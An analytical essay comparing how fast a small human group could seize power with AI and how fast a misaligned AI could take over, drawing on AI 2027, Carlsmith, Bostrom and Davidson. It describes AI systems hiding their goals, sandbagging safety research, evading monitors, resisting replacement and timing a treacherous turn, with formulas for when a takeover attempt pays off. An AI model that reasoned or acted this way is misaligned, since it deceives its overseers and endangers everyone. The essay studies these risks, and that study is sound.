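Hardly anyone wants a few people to hold unchecked power. The public would lose its say, and so would most politicians, generals and billionaires, and every AI company except the winner. Together, these groups control nearly all of the world's money and weapons today, so it is reasonable to expect them to stop a seizure of power. Events in South Korea support this view, since lawmakers, citizens and soldiers there defeated an attempt in one night with almost no preparation.

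Hadshar gives two reasons why opposition might fail, and the first is speed. Courts, elections and social norms developed over centuries to work at human pace, and a sudden seizure backed by a vast AI workforce might be over before they could stop it. This applies best to the military routes and much less to routes that take years. In Seoul, lawmakers needed two and a half hours to gather in one building, and a force that secured the building in the first hour would have beaten them.

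Her second reason is that people may not understand what is happening, because events move too quickly to follow, because the powerful have better tools for making sense of them, or because someone is deliberately misleading the rest. Other urgent matters would compete for attention, including unemployment, the risk of war and arguments over whether AI systems deserve rights. Even wealthy and well-connected people might be unable to tell ordinary lobbying from a change that would permanently end their influence. Some might not resist if they were growing rich from their investments.

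The argument about confusion is more speculative, but it fits Singh's account of coups, in which a majority can lose because its members don't know they are a majority. In Seoul everyone saw the same broadcast, and lawmakers knew from the constitution exactly what to do. There is no such moment when power is concentrated gradually. Hadshar agrees that people would fight it "tooth and nail" if they could easily see what was happening and nothing else seemed more pressing.

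Even widespread opposition to a seizure of power would have to come early, because strikes work only while employers need workers, and soldiers can refuse orders only while armies need soldiers. Hadshar points out that a government with a fully automated army and economy might lose nothing by cancelling an election. Opposition is most useful while AI is being deployed, but during those years the danger still looks hypothetical, and the companies and governments involved have strong reasons to continue. Several of them openly say they want to reach the most advanced AI first.

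## Timing a takeover by a misaligned AI

Past coups give a rough guide to how fast people can seize power, but no AI system has ever taken control of a country, so every published figure for how long an AI takeover would take comes from an argument or a written scenario. These accounts range from an AI preparing in secret and then winning within hours or days to people losing control over the course of many years without any attack.

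### The stages of a takeover

A takeover by a misaligned AI has a longer lead-up than a coup because the AI gets both its goals and its abilities from training, while a human plotter starts with a goal and looks for the means.

| Stage | What sets its length | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acquires unintended goals | The length of training, usually months | Little, unless tests expose the goals |
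| It becomes able to act on them | The pace of AI progress | Rising scores on tests of planning, hacking and persuasion |
| It judges an attempt worthwhile | Its chance of success and its alternatives | Almost nothing |
| It prepares | How much access people give it, and how long physical construction takes | Irregularities in its work, growing reliance on its advice, new factories |
| It acts openly | How much resistance is still possible | Everything, perhaps too late |

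If the takeover starts when the AI first takes a step towards control that nobody intended it to have, the first three stages come before the takeover.

Unintended goals arise because nobody can write goals directly into a large neural network. Developers reward behaviour instead, and if they can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, they reward both. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the consequences at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In January 2027 its best system, Agent-2, mostly has the goals the company intended. Agent-3, which follows in March, flatters its users and hides its failures but isn't plotting anything. By September, Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from the company's and is working against it. The staff can't tell when this changed, because they disagree about what goals their systems have and have no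 way to check.

An AI's abilities are easier to track than its intentions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worries about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Developers can test for all of this, but the tests don't reveal a system's intentions. In *AI 2027*, the safety team learns that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself outside the company, but not whether it would want to.

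The later stages can overlap. Carlsmith has since pointed out that an AI might at first want only somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of avoiding shutdown, and aim to take over later. It would then start preparing before it had decided to take over, and the first signs of preparation would look like ordinary misbehaviour.

### Hidden preparation and a sudden strike

The best-known account of a fast takeover comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. While an AI is weak, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, because its developers would shut down or retrain a system that misbehaved. Once it is so strong that nobody can stop it, that reason disappears. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behavior a "treacherous turn". Such an AI works in secret until it no longer needs to, so little resistance is left when it acts openly.

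Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the outcome is easier to predict than how it would happen. Someone who plays chess against a far stronger program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison is a reason to distrust any list of the ways an AI could win, but it doesn't show how long a takeover would take. It also assumes that both sides start with equal resources, whereas humans would start with almost all of the world's factories, weapons and power stations.

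In the fictional story at the centre of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and secretly gathers money, computers and human helpers. It can't yet run an economy without people, so it causes a disaster that makes them more dependent on AI, and it keeps them working until machines can replace them. Even in this very pessimistic account, a long period passes between the escape and human extinction.

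A takeover that ends in a sudden strike could therefore take years, as long as nobody recognises the preparation. This scenario is so dangerous because the first visible sign may come when it is already too late to respond.

### Whether an AI would wait

An AI that expects its position to improve has a reason to delay. Delay is also risky, because the developer might discover its goals, retrain it or replace it with a newer model, or a rival AI might act first. A simple rule captures the trade-off, on the assumption that the AI values success equally whenever it comes and values nothing else. It should wait another month if

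*(1 − monthly risk of losing the chance) × next month's chance of success > this month's chance of success*

Suppose an AI would have a 50% chance of taking over if it tried now and a 60% chance if it tried next month. If the risk of being discovered or replaced before then is 10%, waiting gives it a 0.9 × 60% = 54% chance, so it waits. If the risk is 20%, waiting gives it a 48% chance, so it acts now.

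An AI's chance of success can't exceed 100%, which limits how long it is worth waiting. If the monthly risk is 5%, an AI gains nothing by waiting once its chance passes 95%. If the risk is 1%, it might wait until its chance reaches 99%, and if the risk is 20%, it would stop waiting at 80% or earlier. An AI that thinks its risk is low can therefore wait until it is more certain of success.

In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-5 reasons that in December 2027 it could plausibly launch an open coup, but that people could probably still switch it off. According to a margin note, Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because it would lose almost nothing by settling space a few years later, while a failed attempt could stop it permanently. An AI that cared mainly about the near future would have less reason to wait.

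It is less clear that a real AI's chances would improve with time. A finished model doesn't become more capable just by waiting. People may trust it with more access, but the AI systems that monitor it also improve. AI companies often replace their best model within months, so a leading model may not have long to act. It could act early, give up, or try to pass its goals on to its successor, as Agent-4 does. The case for waiting a long time therefore depends heavily on whether an AI can influence the training of the next one.

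A patient AI takes longer to seize power, but it spends that time avoiding anything that would alarm people, so they may not have any longer to respond. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon is more likely to act while its chances are poor, and a failed attempt would be a very clear warning. Close monitoring and frequent replacement would therefore make takeover attempts happen earlier and fail more often, although some early attempts might succeed.

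The clearest warnings would probably come from systems that are weaker or less patient than the one that could eventually take over. These warnings help only if people draw the right conclusion from them. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the company responds to signs of trouble with some quick retraining, which removes the signs but not the goals behind them.

### If takeover is hard

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk assumes some systems could take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different routes. The sudden-strike account relies on the same assumption. If it is true, even an AI that wants only a little more than people would give it has a reason to try. Otherwise, much depends on what the AI stands to gain and lose.

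The factors Carlsmith discusses include how much the AI would gain from taking over, how good its best peaceful alternative is, how bad a failed attempt would be and how strongly it objects to the acts a takeover would involve. If the AI weighs outcomes by their probability, they fit into one formula:

*lowest chance of success that justifies an attempt = (value of peaceful alternative − value of failure) ÷ (value of success − value of failure)*

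The values in this table are invented.

| Situation | Success | Peaceful alternative | Failure | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| The AI is nearly content already | 100 | 95 | 0 | 95% |
| Failure is much worse for it | 100 | 60 | −100 | 80% |
| It dislikes the acts required | 70 | 60 | 0 | 86% |

An AI with a 99% chance of success would attempt a takeover in every row, while one with a 70% chance would do so only in the starting case. Developers who can't give an AI exactly the right goals might still delay or prevent an attempt by making peaceful work more attractive to it, or by training it to have a strong aversion to deception or violence.

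This works better when few routes to takeover are open. For instance, if an AI can take over only through deception, an aversion to deception may be enough to prevent it. If a hundred routes are available, the AI can look for one that its training never covered.

Carlsmith also argues that an AI has a motive for a takeover only if it cares about what happens after the time the takeover would take. An AI whose only goal is to fetch a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a three-year takeover. Companies will probably train AI on tasks that last months or a year, such as making a profit, which is a reason to expect goals that extend about that far. The classic argument often assumes an AI that cares about the entire future, and Carlsmith considers this one of its weak points. If he is right, fewer systems would have a motive for a slow takeover than for a fast one.

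None of this gives permanent protection. If AI keeps improving, developers may eventually build systems that could take over easily, and the classic argument would then apply to them. But Carlsmith thinks the weaker systems built before then could be very useful, for example in safety research and cybersecurity. He thinks the length of this intermediate period matters more than the speed of the takeover itself.

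### The dates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusual in giving a date for almost every step. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been holding back. Using tools that read its internal activity, they also find signs that it often thinks about deception and takeover, though neither finding is proof. In October, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings.

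| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes 6–4 to continue | The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain later shuts Agent-4 down |
| November 2027 | Agent-5, built to serve Agent-4, starts work inside the company | The president merges the leading US projects |
| December 2027 | AI reaches superintelligence, and humans have their last plausible chance of control | The United States and China fail to agree on a pause |
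| January 2028 | Officials rely more and more on Agent-5 | OpenBrain has a system with the intended goals, whose reasoning people can read |
| April 2028 | The same trend continues | AI reaches superintelligence |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 has nearly complete autonomy, and monitoring no longer works | The US and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty |
| End of 2028 | Factories make a million robots a month | The robot economy is growing fast |
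| 2029 | The US and Chinese AIs are replaced by a joint successor loyal to neither country | A small circle of people controls the most powerful AI |
| 2030 | The AI kills almost everyone in the middle of the year | China's AI turns against its government |

In the race ending, the company's researchers see the first sign in September 2027, and the last plausible chance to respond passes at the end of December. Insiders therefore have three to four months to respond, and the public, who learn of it in October, have two to three. The attack comes two and a half years after that last chance, so counting the time to respond up to the attack would give almost three years instead of a few months.

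In *AI 2027*, the economy booms and diseases disappear during the time in between. People trust the AI more with each week that passes without a betrayal, and those who still warn about it sound like cranks, so a response becomes less likely as time passes.

The two endings of *AI 2027* differ by two votes on a committee of ten. In the slowdown ending, researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, and the contradictions in their answers provide enough evidence to shut it down. Slowing down delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. But this ending leaves enormous power with a committee of executives and officials. China's AI is also misaligned, and it secretly negotiates a deal for a share of the resources in space, which it might have failed to take by force.

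These dates are much more precise than the evidence for them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on trend lines, their own takeoff model, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but no model produced the political events, including the vote. They say their uncertainty grows sharply after 2026. In the scenario, AI takes one year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans, but they say this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. If the three-month response window changed in proportion, it could be as short as 18 days or as long as 15 months.

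The length of the window depends heavily on the technical assumption that Agent-4 reasons in a form people can't read, rather than in English. If the first AI systems to automate AI research still reasoned in faithful English, the authors write, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

The timing also depends on OpenBrain's assumed lead over its competitors. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) explores a version in which two US rivals enter 2027 only a month behind. With rivals that close, a misaligned AI that waits is more likely to lose its lead to a system with different goals. This gives it more reason to act early, or to make a deal with the other systems, as the US and Chinese AIs do in both endings of *AI 2027*.

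The AI 2027 team has revised its forecasts several times since publication. In July 2025 it moved its median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. That November it added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level general AI, and that its medians had been somewhat later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected to news reports that made the change look larger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians.

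The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier still. All these revisions concern when the dangerous period begins, so they don't show whether the scenario is right to allow a few months for a response.

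The group also wrote a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about what it thinks should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040.

### Losing control without an attack

A takeover could come from many AI systems that seek power separately, without a single AI planning it. Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* allows for this. In one step of the argument, the systems collectively do high-impact damage, which he illustrates with a figure of more than $1 trillion. In the next, their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. If events followed that order, the damage would serve as a warning before the takeover, but the argument doesn't specify how long before.

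Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two slower processes. In the first, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force might reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and a company might raise its profits without making anything more useful. At first people notice the difference and correct it. As AI gets better at hitting the targets and at persuading people that all is well, people find it harder to see what has gone wrong and to change course.

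In the second process, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence. They behave well because this earns them more responsibility, and society comes to depend on them. Then a war, an accident or a natural disaster causes many automated systems to fail at once, and people can't regain control. The final breakdown might be quick, but the point of no return, after which society could not recover from such a failure, might pass years earlier without anyone noticing. Christiano gives no dates for either process.

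Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose power even if no AI deceives anyone or wants power. Their argument resembles Hadshar's about governments that stop needing their citizens, but it also covers economies and cultures, which serve people partly because they need workers and audiences. Changes in one area also encourage changes in the others. For example, a company that replaces its managers with AI may outcompete one that doesn't, then lobby for laws that suit companies like itself.

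How fast this happens depends on how quickly people adopt AI. Judging by earlier technologies, it would probably take years or decades, although competition could shorten that. Outsiders could follow much of it in public figures on employment, wages and tax. The response window might be the longest of any route, but the response delay would also be long, because each step benefits whoever takes it and there is no identifiable attacker.

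Critics doubt that AI would end up in control. One argued that if AI systems are honest enough to report what they are doing, the people who own them will keep the profits and can change course when the results are obviously bad. In that case, a few humans would probably become very powerful. The critic asked for a concrete story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI instead of shareholders or dictators.

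One of the paper's co-authors replied that owners already know little about what their companies do. A chief executive who notices that a harmful practice keeps the company competitive can't end it across the industry alone. The reply explains how people might fail to stop something they dislike, but it doesn't give the story the critic wanted. The disagreement matters more for who would hold power than for timing, since the speed of adoption determines the timing either way.

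### What an AI would still need from people

AI runs on chips that people make, in data centres that people power and repair. *AI 2027* assumes that the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. An AI that destroyed human society before it could replace these workers would soon lose its electricity. This dependence on people is the main physical reason to doubt that a takeover could happen within days of the first superhuman AI.

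Faster thinking would only partly speed up a takeover, because factories still have to buy and assemble equipment. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a human, so it does a century of thinking in half a year. *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of US car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, and in its race ending, production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. To reach that rate in three years from the roughly 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025, output would have to double about every three and a half months. The comparison is rough, because the scenario's robots include vehicles and factory machines as well as humanoids.

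Even at a million robots a month, replacing the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers would take time. The table shows how long it would take to build enough robots to match a given share of them, if output started at that rate and then grew steadily.

| Robots needed | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 36 million (1% of workers) | 19 months | 10 months |
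| 360 million (10%) | 4.4 years | 19 months |
| 3.6 billion (100%) | 7.7 years | 2.4 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. An AI wouldn't need to replace hairdressers or teachers to keep its data centres running, and a robot that works day and night could do the work of several people. But modern chips depend on a supply chain that spans many countries and industries. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the attack comes 18 months after robot production reaches a million a month. If output doubled every year, that would be enough time to build about 32 million robots, equal to just under 1% of the human workforce. The scenario assumes somewhat faster growth, but its takeover would still work only if a number near the lower end of the range were enough.

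One reply is that an AI could use human helpers in place of robots. It could pay people, persuade them or manage them. In *AI 2027*, displaced workers take high-paying jobs at the new factories, and the AI tells them through phones and smart glasses how to build each part. They don't need to know what the factories are ultimately for. Relying on people is risky for the AI, since any of them might become suspicious, refuse to continue or talk to the press. The risk is smaller when the project looks legal and governments support it, as they do in the scenario.

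Another reply is that an AI could take control first and keep people working for as long as it needs them. This considerably weakens the physical objection, because people can lose control well before an AI can do without their labour. Their labour gives them power only if they know they should withhold it and can agree to do so. In the race ending, people could probably still have switched Agent-5 off in December 2027. By mid-2028 it still had too few robots to replace people, but the officials who would have had to order the shutdown almost always followed its advice.

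## Comparing which could come first and which would run faster

A small group might be able to seize power years before any misaligned AI could, but take longer to do it. Which could happen first depends on how capable AI has to be for each scenario and how long it takes to put that AI into armies, ministries and data centres. How long each seizure would take depends on its slowest step after it begins.

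### Why people might need weaker AI

People who want power often have some already. A head of state commands an army, a chief executive controls money and computers, and either can give an AI orders openly. A misaligned AI holds no office and owns no property, and it has to hide its goals from developers who can retrain it or switch it off. AI that reliably obeys its owner might therefore be enough for a coup, while an AI acting alone would also have to be good at deception and long-range planning.

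In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson argues that a president who gets the army's robots to obey him needs no brilliant strategic advice, because the plan is obvious. This kind of coup could therefore become possible before AI is good at strategy, which he expects to happen relatively late. Code and mathematics are easier to train because developers can check the results automatically. A political plan plays out over months or years in a complicated society, so it provides far fewer clear lessons.

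AI has become persuasive sooner than he expected. He mentions an experiment on Reddit in which AI wrote arguments tailored to each reader and, as he remembers it, ranked in about the top one percent for persuasiveness. Filan attributes the work to the University of Zurich and thinks it will probably never be published, because it broke the forum's rules. Persuasive AI would help both a president and a misaligned system, so its early arrival doesn't show which kind of takeover would come first.

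In *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, Edson Reistad makes the broadest claim about which could come first. He posted the piece on the EA Forum in February 2026 during Draft Amnesty, a week when users share unfinished work. He argues that stable totalitarianism requires mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted internal security, all of which need strictly weaker AI than human extinction through misalignment would. In his view, dangerous concentration of power does not even require AI as general as a human mind.

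Reistad compares a dictatorship with extinction, but an AI could take over without killing everyone. An AI that only took control could leave people at work, so it would need less ability than one that killed everyone. The gap between the ability needed for a dictatorship and for an AI takeover is therefore probably smaller than Reistad's comparison suggests.

The word "stable" is the other weakness. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, uses the term for a regime that stays in power for centuries or millennia, and notes that most totalitarian regimes have lasted only a few decades. Cameras and drones might help a group take power long before AI could keep it there for a thousand years. To compare who could seize power first, only the time needed to take it matters.

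*Narrow AI Nanny* also proposes that AI without general intelligence could be enough to gain global power. It says the secret service of a nuclear superpower would most probably be the one to do so, and names the US National Security Agency as a likely candidate. This is untested speculation about what such an agency could do.

The more recent *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026) argues for a smaller claim, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos makes some coups more plausible because fewer people would be needed to cause targeted disruption. Disruption can help plotters, but switching off a ministry's computers, for example, does not make anyone obey them.

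Control over information may have the lowest threshold. Hadshar suggests in *New 80k problem profile*, a post about her article for 80,000 Hours, that people's ability to understand events might reach a point of no return early. If they lose it, they will probably lose the other contests for power too. She found surprisingly little work on how this could happen in practice. In the comments, she adds that dangerous concentration of power may not require superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence alone might come too late.

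### Where the head start is small

The argument is strongest for a head of state. It is weaker for the head of an AI company, who has no legal claim on the army's obedience. In some ways, the company head's position is closer to that of a misaligned AI, since both would have to hide their intentions from employees and get past military inspectors.

Companies have rarely carried out coups. Davidson's main precedent is the US fruit company that arranged a military coup in a much poorer country. He knows of no arms manufacturer that used its own weapons to take over a state. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and because armies buy from several suppliers, those suppliers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If one to three companies had the best AI and it designed most military systems, a coup would also need fewer conspirators.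 But these conditions don't hold yet, and they might arrive no earlier than AI that could take power for itself.

The mechanisms Forethought describes also require different levels of AI capability. Openly loyal AI has to replace soldiers and officials, and secretly loyal AI also has to deceive inspectors. If a leader's only advantage is exclusive access to very capable AI, Davidson thinks the most obvious way to use it is to ask for advice on getting loyal systems deployed. Without deploying loyal systems, the leader would need something like a few automated factories that quickly produced overwhelming weapons, and Davidson thinks it is unclear whether even superintelligent AI could achieve this.

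A misaligned AI might also need less ability than the argument assumes. In Christiano's *What failure looks like*, people gradually hand over important work to systems that appear to do it well. An AI that gains control this way doesn't have to defeat an army, and it may need little more ability than AI that could replace soldiers.

A head of state could probably use AI to seize power before a misaligned AI could do so by force, but nobody has measured how much earlier.

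### How a faster takeoff changes the order

AI can do little to help a coup until someone installs it. Armed forces usually take years to field new weapons, and suppliers can object. Anthropic did so in a dispute that cost it a $200 million contract with the US military, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. If AI keeps improving while armies are still buying and testing it, a more capable misaligned system could arrive before a would-be dictator has working military robots.

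Suppose that AI good enough for a coup arrives two years of progress, at today's pace, before AI good enough for a takeover. The two years are an assumption, chosen to show the effect of speed. The time between the thresholds is then:

*gap in months = 24 ÷ speed-up of AI progress*

The group also needs time to put its AI in place, and so does a misaligned AI. The group is ready first if:

*gap > group's preparation time − AI's preparation time*

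In the last column of the table, the group needs 12 months to prepare and the AI needs 6. These figures are invented.

| Pace of AI progress | Gap between thresholds | Ready first if both need equally long | Ready first if the group needs 6 months more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 24 months | Group, by 24 months | Group, by 18 months |
| Ten times today's | 2.4 months | Group, by 2.4 months | AI, by 3.6 months |
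| Thirty times today's | 0.8 months | Group, by 0.8 months | AI, by 5.2 months |

With these numbers, the misaligned AI would come first if progress ran more than four times as fast as today. This depends on preparation times staying the same. If AI shortened procurement and construction as much as research, all the times would shrink in proportion and the group would still come first. A fast takeoff therefore favours the misaligned AI most when AI research speeds up but armies and ministries do not.

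A misaligned AI that had to prepare in secret might need longer than a president who could order the robots. The president's group would then be ready first at any pace.

The tenfold row is within Forethought's estimates, but the thirtyfold row is faster than Forethought expects without a major new paradigm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for a similar tenfold speed-up in technology generally, a century's progress in a decade, even if AI never improves its own software in a feedback loop. Such progress would help with the design of drones and robots as well as AI, but it would do less to shorten the time an army takes to approve them.

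A gap of a few weeks would also give a plotter little time to check whether his AI was really loyal before a much more capable version replaced it, and rivals would give him a reason not to wait. The prospect of a coup could make the takeoff faster, because the stakes of a race between AI projects are higher if the winner can take control of a country. In a very fast takeoff, the most likely result may be a coup carried out with AI that nobody has had time to check.

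### What slows each seizure down

When people seize power, the slow steps are making decisions, winning supporters and giving the result a legal form. A plotter has to persuade people until AI has replaced enough soldiers and officials. The legal step is partly optional, but a president with loyal robots who wanted to look legitimate would move more slowly than the robots made possible.

A misaligned AI doesn't need to give speeches or appoint judges, but it has to keep its preparations secret. It may have to do its assigned work well, spread its own projects thinly and avoid any sudden gain in resources that an accountant or a monitoring system would notice. It also depends on people to maintain its hardware. A dictator depends on workers too, but most people keep going to work after a coup. They might stop if they learned that an AI had taken control, though an AI that ruled through a human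 figurehead could avoid this problem.

People and AI models also face different deadlines. A president may have four years before the next election and can keep the same plan through several generations of AI, while a particular AI model may have only months before a newer one replaces it.

People disagree about how much of this would matter once one side had superintelligence. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the head of the programme decides to keep control of it. The AI defeats any troops the president sends to the data centres, and DARPA refuses if Congress orders it to hand the system over. On this view, democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it to.

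A reply to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* says that the argument assumes one actor gains uncontested control before anyone else can respond, although dozens of serious competitors in rival countries are working on AI. It adds that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not use it to establish stable governments. The reply also argues that even in a fast takeoff, running a society takes human cooperation, which is hard to sustain.

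The wars are better evidence about holding power than about taking it. In 2003, US-led forces reached the centre of Baghdad within three weeks of invading Iraq, and years of fighting followed. That kind of resistance might give outsiders more time to reverse a seizure of power. But the occupying armies needed local police, officials and interpreters, many of whom would be unnecessary if AI could do their work. The reply based on these wars is therefore convincing for the early period, when AI can win battles but can't yet run a country, and less so afterwards.

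The open phase of either scenario could last hours or days if the robots were already in service, because both would use the same machines. A misaligned AI could carry out most steps faster than a human group, but it might choose to spend longer preparing. We therefore have no good basis for saying that one kind of seizure generally takes less time from start to finish.

### Whether a human in charge slows the AI

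An AI acting alone does seem to have one advantage, which is that it doesn't have to interpret anyone else's instructions. A human has to tell an AI what he wants, and instructions always leave something out. A general who orders an AI to take control of the capital might not say whether it may cut the power to a district with a hospital, fire on police officers who resist, or let a hostile broadcaster stay on air because closing it would look bad. The AI can ask, which takes time, or guess and risk doing something the general would have forbidden.

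The delay could be long. If an operation raises 1,000 such questions and the leader spends five minutes on each, he would need 83 hours, or more than eight days at ten hours a day. By comparison, the coup attempts in Portugal and Spain were decided in about 18 hours. *AI 2027* assumes that its last system thinks 200 times as fast as a person. At that speed, an AI could do as much thinking during each five-minute wait as a person does in almost 17 hours.

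But he doesn't have to answer during the operation. Officers have always planned coups in advance, and an AI could ask him most of the questions weeks earlier. He could also let it decide the less important ones. If it settled 95% of all the questions, the remaining 50 would take him a little over four hours. Taking power is also a fairly narrow aim, and a leader can usually tell whether he has achieved it.

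The delay would be more serious afterwards, when the leader tried to remake a country. People have conflicting wants and change their minds. The leader might approve a project and regret it the same day, or give opposite answers depending on how the AI worded the question. If the AI asked him many questions, its wording would influence him even if it meant well. By then, however, outsiders might have lost their chance to stop him, so his indecision might not help them.

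A human leading a coup therefore slows it down only as long as he makes the decisions himself. He has strong reasons to delegate them, because opponents may be moving quickly and his AI will usually seem to know better. The more he delegates, the closer the coup comes to the speed of an AI takeover, and the less he can tell whether he still controls it.

### Coups that use a misaligned AI

Davidson told Filan that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of a robot army. A president who wrongly believed his AI was loyal might do so, stage a successful coup and lay the groundwork for an AI takeover. The coup could succeed even if nobody had solved the problem of making AI do what people intend, as long as the AI seemed loyal.

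This case has two points of no return. The first comes when the public and the other institutions can no longer remove the leader, and the second when the leader can no longer remove the AI. Between them, only the leader and his circle could still stop the AI, and they would have just removed most of the people able to warn them. Outsiders would see a human coup, and possibly no one would see the signs of an AI takeover.

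Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's study, discussed how the two risks interact in online comments on it. A reader had suggested that preventing coups might do more harm than good if rule by a small group were only a tenth as bad as rule by AI and prevented an AI takeover by ending the race to build AI. Finnveden agreed that the danger of an AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, because the race within that country would be over. There would also be new evidence, because the AI would have been able to seize a country and would have handed it to the person who gave the orders.

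He disagreed that coups would therefore mostly replace AI takeovers. A plotter has to trust AI to help him seize power, and can't easily use people to supervise it, because most people oppose what he is doing. An attempted coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power. If the AI doesn't do so, it was probably trustworthy, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely without the coup. On this reasoning, successful human coups happen mainly in cases where nobody would otherwise have taken over.

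He received a sceptical reply. The international race would continue and could still be reckless. A misaligned AI that had found a human leader useful for taking over the United States might still find him useful as it gathered more power. Almost nobody wants a coup, and some of the measures that would have prevented it, such as better information security and checks for hidden goals in AI systems, also reduce the risk from misaligned AI. If a coup happened anyway, the world would have failed to take those measures and would probably have neglected other basic precautions too.

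An example with invented numbers shows where they differ. People attempt 100 coups, 60 with loyal AI and 40 with misaligned AI, and all of them defeat the old government. The loyal systems always hand over power. Some misaligned systems keep it at once, and the rest hand it over and wait.

| Misaligned systems that wait | Coups that appear to succeed | Share of those with misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
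| 10 of 40 | 70 | 14% |
| 30 of 40 | 90 | 33% |
| 40 of 40 | 100 | 40% |

A leader who receives power from his AI has good evidence that it is loyal if few misaligned systems wait. If all of them wait, he has learned nothing, and the share stays at the original 40%. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many misaligned systems would wait. An AI that values reliability over speed, like the one in *AI 2027*, would wait.

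Finnveden accepted part of the reply. He had assumed that a country whose AI was capable enough for a coup would soon be able to end the international race too, and he granted that this assumption fails if the race is very close. He also thought the remaining disagreement was partly about definitions. If AI systems are almost certain to end up in control, and are using a leader who believes he is in charge, the event could be called a human takeover or an AI takeover, and it is equally dangerous either way.

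Another participant listed ways plotters would raise the risk of an AI takeover. They might train AI to conceal its loyalties and pass inspections, deploy it widely without safeguards, or follow its plans without understanding them. A misaligned AI could also encourage ambitious people by offering each more power while it increased its own influence. The participant compared this to the Spanish conquistadors, who gained territory in the Americas by dividing local rulers. These links make it hard to treat the probabilities of a human power grab and an AI takeover as independent, and a forecast that adds them together would count some events twice.

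Hadshar reports in her *New 80k problem profile* that some people don't find the distinction between human and AI takeover meaningful. They expect most takeovers to involve both human and AI power-seeking and to be hard to classify at the time, and they think most of the value of the future would be lost whoever won. Hadshar says she chose her own categories opportunistically, based on the papers she likes, and would be surprised if they were the best ones. She treats gradual disempowerment, one of these categories, as a source of power concentration, although it could equally leave AI in control.

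The distinction between a human power grab and an AI takeover is still useful for timing, because the two can leave different evidence. A president who wants loyal robots leaves contracts, orders and dismissals that others can find, while a misaligned AI might leave only odd results in a company's records. Someone who looked only for an ambitious human, or only for a misbehaving AI, could miss a case that involved both.

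### The routes side by side

In the table below, only the figures for elected leaders come from observed cases, and those leaders did not use AI. The other durations are inferences or come from written scenarios. The thresholds are judgements about what each route would need.

| Route | AI needed | Slowest step | Likely duration | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader removes checks on power | Good enough to do officials' work | Elections, terms of office and court appointments | 3 to 18 years in past cases, perhaps less with AI | High, but people disagree about what it means |
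| Head of state with openly loyal robots | Able to replace soldiers, with no need for superhuman strategy | Years of military deployment | Hours, or a gradual slide | High during deployment |
| Secret loyalties | Able to deceive the best available inspectors | Years of passing the loyalty into military systems | Hours once in place | Low |
| Hacking of military AI | Superhuman at cyber offence, and ahead of the defenders | The military's own deployment, over years | Hours once in place | Low until the attack |
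| Company secretly builds an army | Far ahead of all rivals after a large intelligence explosion | Months to years of building factories | Days or weeks once the factories exist | Factories visible, purpose hidden |
| Coup with secretly misaligned AI | Able to replace soldiers and appear loyal | Deployment, then the AI's own preparations | Hours for the coup, unknown for the AI takeover | Coup visible, AI takeover perhaps not |
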